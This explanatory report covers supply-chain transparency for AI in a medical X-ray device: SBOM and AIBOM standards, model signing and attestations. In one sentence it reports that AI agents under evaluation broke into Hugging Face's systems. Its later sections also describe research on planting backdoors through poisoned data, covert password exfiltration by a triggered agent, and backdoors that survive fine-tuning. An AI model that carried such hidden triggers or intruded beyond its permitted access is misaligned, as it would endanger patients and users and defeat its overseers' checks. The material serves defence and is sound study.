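| Identifiers | Keys for looking it up in databases | pkg:pypi/quickinfer@2.4.1 |
| Hash value | A fingerprint of the file | 9c41… (64 characters) |
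| Hash algorithm | The method that produced the fingerprint | SHA-256 |
| Licence | The terms of use | Apache-2.0 |
| Dependency relationship | Which component needs which | The device software includes quickinfer |

A hash algorithm turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash. Two firms that compute the same SHA-256 hash can therefore be practically certain that they have identical files, even if the files have different names.

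The dependency relationships link the entries into a tree. For example, the device includes quickinfer, which may in turn include a mathematics library. CISA expects the SBOM to cover every level of this tree, whereas the 2021 list required only the top level.

### How a tool finds known flaws

Public databases record known flaws together with the identifiers and versions of the affected software. A scanning tool reads the SBOM and looks up each identifier. It flags a component if the identifier matches and

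v₁ ≤ v < v₂

where v is the version in the product, v₁ is the first version with the flaw and v₂ is the first version without it. Suppose a database lists a flaw in quickinfer that appeared in version 2.0.0 and that the volunteers fixed in 2.4.3. The X-ray device uses 2.4.1, so the tool flags it and follows the dependency relationships up to every product that contains the library. The integrator then assesses each product and can publish the results as VEX statements.

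CISA also wants readers to be able to conclude that a product is unaffected by a flaw if its SBOM does not list the flawed component. This conclusion is sound only if the SBOM is complete.

Version ranges rarely work for models. They depend on versions following one another and a later one fixing the flaw, but the university group gave its weights file no version number and may never release another. A hash is more useful. If the researcher who found the backdoor publishes the hash of the bad file, a tool can find every SBOM that lists it. The tool will miss fine-tuned copies, and even copies with identical weights saved in another file format, because their hashes differ.

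### What counts as a component

An SBOM can only be complete if people agree on what belongs in it. Reichmann and colleagues compared official definitions and found that they conflict. A service that a program calls over a network counts as a component under the US executive order on cybersecurity, but not under the definition used by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. Code that a program loads while running counts under BSI's definition but not, on the researchers' reading, under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Both cases arise in the X-ray device, which calls a hosted model and loads weights from a file at startup.

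The researchers propose counting any outside part that ships as executable code or runs with the product, since such parts can introduce vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether this includes weights, which determine what the code produces but are not instructions themselves. CISA counts AI systems and hosted services as components but lets an SBOM leave out files that aren't code, so an integrator could omit the weights file and still claim to meet the baseline. An SBOM limited to the shipped software would also omit the training tools, such as the program that mirrors X-rays.

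The same researchers also tested five popular SBOM generators: cdxgen, syft, trivy, ORT and Microsoft's sbom-tool. They built test projects with known components in six programming languages, so they could check each SBOM for accuracy. The tools were good at finding components that developers had installed with a package manager, but almost entirely missed those added when the software is built or run. No tool covered every route by which outside code enters a product. The researchers conclude that the tools cannot yet produce an SBOM good enough for security.

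Their tests covered code, but an integrator should expect similar trouble with weights that a device loads at startup. The integrator should add the image model to the SBOM by hand and check after each new build that the entry is still there.

### The G7 elements for AI

CISA's baseline applies to AI software but adds no AI-specific fields. For those, it refers to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (2026), which lists 50 elements in seven clusters. Suppliers are to provide these elements in addition to an ordinary SBOM. Germany and Italy led the work, which develops the outline in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

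| Cluster | Number of elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself: author, version, date, tool, signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole AI system: components, data flows, intended application area |
| Models | 13 | Each model: version, hash, training, licence, limitations, lineage |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset: origin, collection, labelling, sensitivity, hash |
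| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certificates, links to known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operating figures such as uptime |

The most important elements for safety are those that connect a model to its test results. The integrator tested one particular set of weights, and the model's version and hash show whether a device contains that set. CISA's baseline defines the hash as that of an "executable" file, which leaves it unclear whether a weights file should be hashed. The G7 list resolves this by giving the weights file as an example of what to hash.

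A model's lineage is the record of which earlier model it came from. The G7 list includes lineage in the model's description, along with known weaknesses. A second element, training properties, covers the methods used at each stage, from initial training to fine-tuning. An integrator needs both to trace a problem back through several owners.

The bill of materials lists the intended application area twice, once for the system and once for the model. For the X-ray device, the system entry would be medical use, while the model entry would be recognising objects in photographs, the purpose for which the university group designed it. A mismatch like this does not rule the model out, but an assessor can use it to decide where to ask for evidence.

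Many of the elements accept a web link instead of an answer. For training properties, the list's only example is a link to documentation such as a model card. A supplier can therefore fill in that field with a link to a page that no tool can interpret and that may later disappear. The group also considered an element for how much an AI system decides on its own, but left it out, partly because countries may handle it through their safety rules.

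The G7 elements are voluntary. The group states that they create no requirements, standards or legislation, although some countries may already require some of the same information by law. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's announcement of 13 May, describes them as guidelines on what people can reasonably expect. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm note, says that following the guidance could help organisations meet some legal obligations. An integrator can make the elements binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

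### Models and datasets in CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 list describes what to record but does not specify a format. Most SBOMs use either CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. Firms tend to choose CycloneDX for managing security flaws and SPDX for tracking licences and provenance, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025).

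In CycloneDX, a shortened entry for the fine-tuned image model and its training films could look like this:

```json
{
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "xray-films",
      "name": "Training films",
      "version": "2026-03"
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Collapsed lung classifier",
      "version": "3.0",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b27e..." }],
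      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "approach": { "type": "supervised" },
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "xray-films" }]
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The dataset is a separate component, and the model's entry refers to it as "xray-films". If the integrator later finds mislabeled films in the dataset, a tool can list every model trained on it.

Since version 3.0, released in April 2024, SPDX has grouped its fields into profiles, with one for AI models and another for datasets. The table compares SPDX with CycloneDX. The CycloneDX column draws partly on *Minimum Elements*, a proposal to extend sbomqs, an open-source program that scores SBOMs.

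| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The component is a model | Type "machine-learning-model" | AI profile |
| Version | version | packageVersion |
| Training | modelCard, under modelParameters | informationAboutTraining, hyperparameter |
| Limitations and biases | modelCard | limitation, knownBias |
| The component is a dataset | Type "data" | Dataset profile |
| Origin of the data | Link to a datasheet | originatedBy, dataCollectionProcess |
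| Preparation of the data | Link to a datasheet | dataPreprocessing |

Either format will do for the X-ray device. The integrator should use the standard field names, because other firms' tools search for them.

### Entries for the X-ray device

The inference library's entry is complete because everything in it is public. The image model needs two entries, one for the downloaded file, with the university group as producer, and one for the fine-tuned weights, with the integrator as producer. Using two entries also avoids a conflict between the two sets of guidance. CISA asks for a single producer for each component, while the G7 list allows several for a model, including the firms that pre-trained and fine-tuned it.

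| Field | Downloaded file | Fine-tuned image model | Hosted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | University group | Integrator | Commercial supplier |
| Version | Unknown; downloaded 3 February 2026 | 3.0 | Name reported by the service; last tested 12 October 2026 |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the file | SHA-256 of the new file | Unknown |
| Licence | The group's open licence | Integrator's own, subject to the group's | Supplier's terms of service |
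| Derived from | Unknown | Downloaded file, identified by its hash | Unknown |
| Training data | Photographs; contents unknown | Integrator's X-rays, listed separately | Unknown |
| Intended application | Recognising objects in photographs | Sorting adult chest X-rays | Producing text of any kind |

### What the entries cannot state

Three gaps in the table will remain however carefully the integrator fills it in. The most obvious is the training data. CISA requires an SBOM's author to mark each missing item as either unknown to the author or deliberately withheld by the author. An integrator writing the SBOM would therefore label the training data for both outside models "unknown". But the university group may never have recorded where its photographs came from, whereas the language model's supplier probably has records and will not share them. The integrator should add a note explaining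 this difference, because it can negotiate with the supplier.

Even a full list of datasets would not necessarily show which ones overlap. Comparing dataset hashes shows whether two firms have the same file, but not whether two different files contain some of the same X-rays. To check that, the integrator would need a hash for each X-ray, and would still find only exact duplicates.

The integrator also can't compute a hash for the hosted language model, because it has no model file. CISA says to mark the value unknown in such cases. The supplier could publish a hash, but the integrator could not check that the service was running the matching weights. The version field is not much better, because a supplier can change the model behind a service without changing the service's name. CISA expects a new SBOM for every new version, but an integrator can't issue one for a change it doesn't know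 about. CISA acknowledges that hosted software changes so often that frequent SBOMs could overwhelm both sides, and leaves the problem for future work.

An SBOM can still omit the link between a fine-tuned model and its exact base. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another needs in order to operate. The device doesn't need the downloaded base model once fine-tuning is finished, so an SBOM that strictly follows this definition would leave it out. Under the G7 list, an SBOM also records when one component is "largely derived" from another, which fixes the omission.

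Such a record is a claim that hashes cannot verify, because fine-tuning changes the hash of the weights completely. Someone with both files could compare the weights directly. Nearly all of them would match if the integrator froze most of the layers, but the comparison would be harder to interpret if it retrained every layer. The record may also be too vague to identify the base model. A specialist firm might state that its model comes from "ResNet-50", but that is a network design shared by many different sets of weights. An integrator buying such a model should ask for the hash of the base file.

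### Trials of inventories for AI

Few studies have tested inventories for AI, and most are by the people who designed the formats. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe how an open working group wrote the SPDX profiles. The group started in 2021 and had held 82 meetings with 92 participants by May 2024. They report that it kept 36 of the 103 fields it considered, but their counts of 20 for models and 18 for datasets add up to 38. Only eleven fields are mandatory, because the group prioritized adoption by firms over complete records.

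They then checked the format in four ways:

- **Laws and standards.** The format had a place for 13 of the 14 items that the EU AI Act requires for registering high-risk systems. It also had a place for everything they drew from US and European medical device rules.
- **Published needs.** It could represent all 46 requirements that they extracted from eight studies.
- **Interviews.** Ten practitioners from outside the group described what they would want to record about an AI system. The format covered all of it except configuration and deployment, which the group had postponed.
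- **A company trial.** A large software company found that the format could supply every field in its internal ethics and legal checklists and 60% of the fields in its model cards.

These results mostly show that the format has room for the information, and they leave open whether anyone will have it to enter. Project members also did much of the matching themselves, and according to the paper, the good fit with medical device rules comes partly from general free-text fields.

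In the company trial, automatic collection from websites and online services filled only 40% of the fields when the company documented other people's models. Someone had to find the rest by hand or leave it blank. One interviewee, an executive at a health care software firm, called the traceability of AI systems "a general mystery across the industry".

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the inventory automatically while a model runs. It extends CycloneDX for secure computing facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. In a simulated facility, the team ran a model that predicts cancer outcomes and compared manual records, an ordinary SBOM and the automated inventory. In further tests on 17 data analyses, the system checked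 6,520 software components and found 181 known vulnerabilities.

The paper reports a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 91.4%, so about one in 26 of the system's matches was wrong and it missed about one in 12 vulnerabilities. Analysts' time per check fell from 110 minutes to 41. The researchers also rebuilt the software environment with 98.7% fidelity, although the result was identical bit for bit at only three of four sites. They acknowledge that they tested under controlled conditions. The vulnerability figures cover known flaws in ordinary software, so they provide no evidence that the inventory would help anyone find a fault in a model's behaviour.

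The paper's template gives the model the type "ai-model", while CycloneDX uses "machine-learning-model". The paper's checking program would not detect the mismatch, because it accepts any text as a type. A hospital's tool that searched for the standard type would not find the model.

A second paper by some of the same researchers, *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026), addresses components that appear only at run time. Reichmann and colleagues found that existing tools miss these components. The paper describes three cooperating programs, called agents. One records the starting environment, another monitors what the software loads as it runs, and the third assesses whether known flaws are exploitable and drafts VEX statements. The agents follow fixed policies and do not learn.

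The researchers compared the system with ReproZip, SciUnit and ProvStore, three tools for recording how a computation ran. They report that it captured run-time components better and required little extra computing, and that each agent added something the others could not. But they acknowledge that the three tools serve partly different purposes, and the tests again took place in controlled settings. For the X-ray device, such a system could record which weights file the device loaded on a given morning, but it could not detect a change to the hosted language model, because that model runs on the supplier's computers.

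### What a list of parts leaves out

An SBOM lists a product's parts but does not show whether they are safe. The SBOM for the X-ray device would have the same fields whether the image model missed 6% of collapsed lungs or 60%. The performance cluster in the G7 list has no element for how often a model gives the wrong answer. Its examples are resistance to manipulation and operating figures such as uptime and response time. An integrator can link to a model card that reports accuracy, but a card for the university group's model would report accuracy on photographs, not X-rays.

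A clean scan can also give false reassurance. If a scanner finds no known flaws in a popular library, that is some evidence that the library is secure, because many people look for flaws in popular libraries and publish what they find. For the image model, the same result may only mean that nobody has looked. The G7 group says that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient on its own and needs to be connected to scanning tools and security advisories.

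### Should suppliers have to disclose?

These records are more useful when suppliers fill in the fields that only they can fill. The main argument for legally requiring them to do so is that those who benefit are often several companies further down the supply chain. For example, the firm that most needs to know about a poisoned photograph collection may have bought its model from a company that fine-tuned another company's model. The firm has no contract with whoever trained the original model on the photographs, so it cannot demand a list of the training datasets, and no single buyer in between has much reason to pay for one.

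Suppliers have reasonable objections to listing their training data. A list can reveal trade secrets, invite copyright claims or expose personal information. It also shows attackers which public collections are worth poisoning. For a model trained on billions of web pages, a complete list would be too long for most integrators to use.

The alternative is to rely on the market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) examines how supply and demand could widen the use of AIBOMs, and cites OWASP's open-source tools as a sign of growing interest among security specialists. A market approach is attractive because suppliers would produce inventories that buyers use, but it works only if inventories are cheap to make and buyers ask for them.

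The evidence so far is discouraging about both supply and demand. Automatic collection filled only 40% of the fields in the company trial, and a machine learning engineer told Rajbahadur and colleagues that start-ups usually give documentation a low priority. Software users rarely request even ordinary SBOMs. One reason, according to the agentic AIBOM paper, is that about 95% of the known flaws in listed components cannot be exploited in the finished product, so users who followed up every match would waste most of their time. Better VEX statements could reduce that burden, but they would not give a small device maker more influence over a large AI laboratory.

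A limited legal duty to disclose seems justified for commercial suppliers. They already know a model's version and hash, the model it was directly built from, and the names of the main datasets, and they can easily share these details. The full contents of the training data are more sensitive, but a supplier could show them to a regulator in confidence. A legal duty would achieve less with volunteers and university groups, who may stop publishing models. Websites that create the entry automatically when someone uploads a model would help them more.

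Any such law would also have to specify which fields a supplier may not withhold. CISA's baseline lets an SBOM's author mark an item as withheld. The recipient may then treat the SBOM as incomplete, but a small integrator with no other supplier would probably have to accept it.

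## Checking where a model came from and whether it was altered

Whoever writes an SBOM entry may have no way to check it. The integrator of the X-ray device listed a university group as the producer of the downloaded weights because the hosting website named that group. But anyone can open an account there under a similar name, and the file could have changed between the group's computers and the integrator's.

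Cryptography can settle most questions about whether a file is genuine. Showing that a genuine file is safe is much harder, because the group that trained the model could have used poisoned photographs without noticing.

### From the training data to the device

| Step | What can go wrong | Example for the image model |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Data poisoning | An outsider adds altered photographs to a public collection that the group uses |
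| Training | The trainer plants a backdoor | A dishonest member of the group tampers with the training run |
| Publishing | Someone alters the weights | A thief with the group's password replaces the file |
| Choosing a download | Look-alike upload | The integrator takes a file from an account with nearly the same name |
| Loading | The file runs code | Opening the file installs a program on the integrator's computer |
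| Fine-tuning and building | A bad tool or library enters the build | An update to a training tool steals the integrator's passwords |

Poisoned data or a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor in a model before its developer releases it. The released file is then genuine and will pass every check of its origin and integrity, despite containing the backdoor.

### Hashes

The simplest check is to compare hashes. The publisher posts the SHA-256 hash of its weights file, and the integrator computes the hash of the copy it downloaded. If the two match, the integrator has the same file that the published hash was computed from.

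A matching hash does not show who published the hash. If the hash is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who can replace the file can also replace the hash, so the integrator should look for the hash somewhere else, such as in the group's research paper. If there is no second source, the integrator can record the file's hash on the day of the download. This record lets the integrator detect any later change to the file, whether on its own servers or in a device at a hospital, but it doesn't prove that the downloaded file was genuine.

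### Signatures

A digital signature connects a hash to a person or an organisation. The publisher keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and gives everyone the matching public key. A signing program combines the private key with the hash to produce the signature. Anyone can then run the check:

verify(public key, hash, signature) = valid or invalid

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes, and a signature made for one file is invalid for any other.

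A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and, for a language model, a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. The model-signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, covers these files together. The signing program first writes a manifest listing the path and hash of every file (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). The signature covers the whole manifest, so a change to any listed file makes the check fail (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is stored separately, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

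The integrator also has to decide whose signature to accept. With Sigstore, a free signing service, a publisher can sign through an online account instead of keeping a signing key secure for years. The sample commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person checking a model to enter the identity they expect and the identity provider that confirms it. This is essential because someone with a look-alike account can sign an imitation of the model, and that signature will be valid for their account.

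A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not prove that the training data was clean, that the model works, or that the signer had not stolen the key.

Signatures may later cover more of a model's history. Maruseac and colleagues say OpenSSF is working on adding details such as training data sources, and Google (2025) lists signing datasets as a future goal. Even then, the signature would show only that the publisher made a statement about its data, not that the statement was true.

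Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The release page for Sigstore's signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), labels it "alpha", meaning an early version, so a device maker should validate it for its intended use before relying on it.

Even if the university group never signs anything, the integrator can sign its own fine-tuned weights and have the device verify the signature at startup. This is safer than storing a hash next to the weights, because an intruder who could replace the weights could probably replace the hash too, but could not forge the signature.

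Signing a model file doesn't help an integrator verify a hosted model, because the integrator never receives the file. In an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that no production system signs each answer to tie it to a particular model version and its training data.

### Build attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file. One format for such statements is in-toto, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what a statement about a software build should contain. For the inference library, the process would work as follows:

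1. A build service fetches a known version of the library's source code.
2. It builds the package and computes the package's hash.
3. It signs a statement that names the source version, the build instructions and the hash.
4. The integrator checks the service's signature, compares the hash with its own copy and confirms that the source is the one it expected.

If everything matches, the integrator knows that this service built the package from that public source code, so nobody added code in between. The source code may still contain flaws. The proof also depends on the build service. SLSA's first build level only requires the statement to exist, while the third requires the service to prevent the people whose code it builds from accessing its signing key.

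Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* recommends a similar framework for AI. An attestation for a training run could list the hashes of the datasets, the training program, the starting weights and the finished weights. It would prove that the service ran that program on those files, but not that the files were free of poison. If someone later found that one of them was poisoned, every buyer could check whether its model's training run had used that file. The service has to record this information during training, so the university group cannot produce a reliable attestation for its model now.

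### Model files that run code

Many developers save models with pickle, a standard feature of Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can start any program. Loading a pickle file from an unknown source is therefore as risky as running software from that source.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that people have found numerous malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the dominant public website for sharing models. The site scans uploads against lists of permitted and forbidden instructions, but the paper points out that such lists are never complete. *PickleBall* (2025) proposes a safer way to load pickle files. It also cites a report by the security firm JFrog about models with a "silent backdoor", which in that report means remote access to the victim's computer, not hidden behaviour in the model.

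It is simpler to use a format that holds only numbers and their labels, such as Safetensors. If the loader is written correctly, opening such a file cannot run code. But the format does not check the numbers, so a backdoor in the weights will survive conversion from pickle to Safetensors. Other files in the same download can also be malicious. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research on settings files that run code during loading without any change to the model file.

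The same study shows how far risky files spread. The researchers searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a scanner from the security firm Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22%) in use across more than 5,000 projects. Developers had also fine-tuned flagged models into 419 new ones. One model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads, and some of the 24 models based on it had inherited its risky file format.

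A flag means that a scanner found something dangerous in a file's format or design, but the study doesn't establish how many of the flagged files would do harm. For integrators, the more useful finding is that none of the recurring patterns in code from 817 projects included a check of where a model came from. Developers often turned off protections or relied on default settings. The method finds only common patterns in the code, so it would miss a company that checks models before its programmers can download them.

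### Why rebuilding fails for training

With ordinary software, several people can also build the same source code independently and compare the hashes. If the build process always gives identical results, a match shows that the published program came from that source and that nobody tampered with it on the way.

To do the same for a model, the integrator would need the original training data, which the university group hasn't published, and enough computing power to repeat the training. Even with both, the hashes would probably differ. Training starts from random numbers and shows the examples to the model in random order. The integrator could reuse the group's random numbers if the group had saved them, but rounding would remain a problem. Suppose a computer keeps three digits:

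(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

Both lines add the same three numbers, but rounding removes each 0.4 in the first. Chips that train models perform many additions at once, and the order can vary between runs and between types of chip. The resulting differences are tiny, but they grow because each training step builds on the one before. Two runs that nobody tampered with can therefore end with different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

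The 98.7% fidelity that Radanliev and colleagues report comes from analyses such as predicting cancer outcomes with XGBoost, a program that builds sets of decision trees. Such a model is far simpler than an image network and easier to rebuild, so the figure is a poor guide to rebuilding image networks.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses an alternative in which the trainer supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training program correctly. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The approach also suits only a supplier that provides computing power and follows instructions. The university group chose its own data and methods, so a proof that it had followed them would not show that the data and methods were sound.

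### How little poisoned data is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (usually words or parts of words), that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that far fewer poisoned documents can be enough. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on text containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

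The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The researchers got similar results with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of two existing models to make the models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

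These results do not make 250 a general threshold. Gibberish is easy to teach and to notice, and the largest model tested was small by commercial standards. The team also didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that commercial models later go through. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The study covers only language models, so it is more relevant to the X-ray device's hosted model than to its image model.

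*SilentCall* (2026) extends the finding to a more harmful behaviour. It describes an agent, a language model that can operate other programs, fine-tuned to secretly send out passwords whenever the date in its instructions fell in 2026. The user saw the same reply whether or not the agent sent them. The attack's success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

Random sampling is a poor way to find poisoned training data. If an attacker has put 250 poisoned items into a collection of a million, a reviewer who inspects 1,000 items at random has about a 22% chance of seeing even one of them, and would still have to recognise it. Controlling who can add data is more effective. The integrator can do this for its own X-rays, but model developers who collect text from the public web cannot. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia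 text that ends up in training sets.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has planted a backdoor and can tell a paying customer how to change the last digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

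The first of the paper's two main proofs applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that checks for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers, and who can't break the signature scheme, has no feasible way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so using a larger test set does not help.

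That proof does not establish whether someone who examines the weights could find the backdoor. The second proof addresses this question for some simple types of model, including a network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen units. In this case, the trainer uses the agreed program and clean data and tampers only with the random numbers. Nobody can feasibly tell the result from an honestly trained model, even with the weights and the training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Rebuilding the model from the same random numbers would only reproduce the backdoor.

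Nobody has proved the same for deep networks such as the image model, and the paper leaves the question open. It also suggests that backdoors planted by poisoning data are probably not undetectable, because existing statistical methods can pick up traces of them. The result still matters to safety engineers because it rules out a general certificate of "no backdoor" for a classifier from a trainer they don't trust.

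The paper proposes a defence that doesn't require detection. It adds random noise to each input to disrupt a trigger made up of small changes. This works only if the integrator knows roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design a trigger that withstands it. On chest X-rays, the noise could also hide the collapsed lung itself.

### What current scanners find

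Most attackers will not use the strongest known method, so imperfect detection can still be useful. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, looks for backdoors in language models without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, where the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models.

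Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the formula for tests without failures, they rule out only rates above about 21%. Even if the true rate were 1%, and one model in a thousand had a backdoor, a firm that scanned 1,000 models would get about ten false alarms for each backdoor it found. The firm should therefore investigate a positive result rather than accuse the publisher.

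Other methods examine a model's internal signals while it runs. The same paper describes simple detectors that use these signals to detect when a backdoor is about to act. The detectors ranked triggered cases above normal ones more than 99% of the time, but the tests used models in which researchers had planted the backdoors themselves.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that gives investigators hints about a model's hidden behavior. One test model stopped following its safety rules when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method did not find the lines, but it pointed to requests in which someone plays an old-fashioned character, which a human investigator could use as a starting point.

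None of this work covers the X-ray device well. These methods are for language models, so they don't apply to the image model, and only the supplier of the hosted language model can examine its internal signals.

### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which sometimes erases a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an older image backdoor whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the victim retrained all the layers.

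However, attackers can plan for fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues designed a backdoor that stays dormant in the published model and becomes active only after the victim fine-tunes it on clean data. They compared it with older methods on several image models, including ResNet-50. In one test, the victim fine-tuned the model to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals, and the attacker wanted the trigger to make it answer "no tumour" on images from a fourth. Another test used aerial photographs, with "parking lot" as the attacker's answer. The table gives the share of images that the trigger switched to the attacker's answer after full fine-tuning of ResNet-50.

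| Backdoor | Tumour images | Aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 72% | 87% |
| Hibernated | 63% | 12% |
| FAB | 58% | 18% |
| Latent | 2% | 0.1% |

The model still classified 88% of normal tissue images correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack. Backdoors that survive full fine-tuning are not entirely new. Although the paper stresses how often the older backdoors fail, two of them also did well on the tumour images, and the margins of error for the three highest figures overlap.

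The team then tried seven defences. Six either did not reliably remove the backdoor without making the model much less useful, or removed it only until the model was fine-tuned further. The seventh worked, but it applies only to CLIP, a type of model trained on captioned pictures, so it would not help with a ResNet-50.

The attacker must guess the victim's task. The paper gives the example of an attacker who expects the victim to build a pneumonia detector and collects a few public X-rays that show pneumonia. The researchers do not claim that the attack works on unrelated tasks. An attack on everyone who downloads the university group's model would therefore probably fail, but one aimed at chest X-ray devices could succeed.

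The evidence on language models is similar. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a purpose-built backdoor that still worked 99–100% of the time after further training on programming and mathematics problems. A plain update of the whole model, without any examples from the original task, reduced this to 67% but also made the model worse at that task. When the researchers froze part of the model, the backdoor survived completely. An integrator that freezes most layers to save time or data should expect any backdoor in those layers to remain.

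Fine-tuning is not a safeguard, so an integrator should not claim it as one in a risk file. A scan of the downloaded file may miss a dormant backdoor, so the integrator should also scan the fine-tuned weights.

### How often attacks happen

Researchers created almost all of the backdoors described so far. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Jaushin Lee, who runs the security company Zentera Systems, says that manipulated weights are still mainly a subject for research and conference demonstrations, and that most real incidents hit developers' everyday tools and public package collections. His example is the Phantom Raven campaign. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and the attackers publish malicious packages under those names.

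Lee gives one vendor's impression rather than a count of incidents, but the public record mostly supports it. Infosecurity Magazine lists two cases as evidence of the danger to AI. In 2022, attackers got a malicious package into the daily test versions of PyTorch, a widely used training library. They replaced ordinary software, not a model, although the article calls this an example of "model swaps and backdoors". In 2023, researchers demonstrated a backdoor by altering a popular open model to spread misinformation on particular prompts and uploading it to a public website, where it looked legitimate.

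Model distributors such as Hugging Face are another weak point. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems, where a malicious dataset had run code on a server (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruders altered any public model.

The lack of known attacks through model weights is only limited evidence that none have happened. Victims notice stolen passwords, but a good backdoor leaves no sign until someone uses it, and few buyers look for one. Still, attackers have good reasons to prefer other methods. Malicious code on a developer's computer is useful to them immediately, while a model with a backdoor is useful only if a firm builds it into a product and the attacker can then feed it the trigger. An ordinary thief has little reason to make that effort, but someone who wants to sabotage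 a hospital or a power plant might.

An integrator should deal first with the attacks that criminals already use. It can refuse pickle files, load new models only on an isolated computer, and pin the exact version and hash of every package and model. These measures take little effort and work against tampered packages and models. Scanning for backdoors is worth adding for a model that could injure someone, but the integrator should not relax the other safeguards because a scan finds nothing.

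### Tracing the X-ray device's models

Suppose the university group published its weights as a pickle file, without a signature or a hash. The integrator opens the file on a computer with no network connection and no patient data, saves the weights in Safetensors format, and records the hashes of both files. It then finds a second copy of the pickle file on the university's website, whose hash matches that of the original download. An attacker would have had to replace the file in both places, so the integrator can be fairly confident that the weights are the group's.

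These steps don't show how the group trained the model, so the integrator lists "no backdoor" as unverified in the model's record. If a trigger made the model miss a collapsed lung, the device's maximum waiting time would still limit the harm. The integrator signs the fine-tuned weights, and the device will not start if the signature is invalid.

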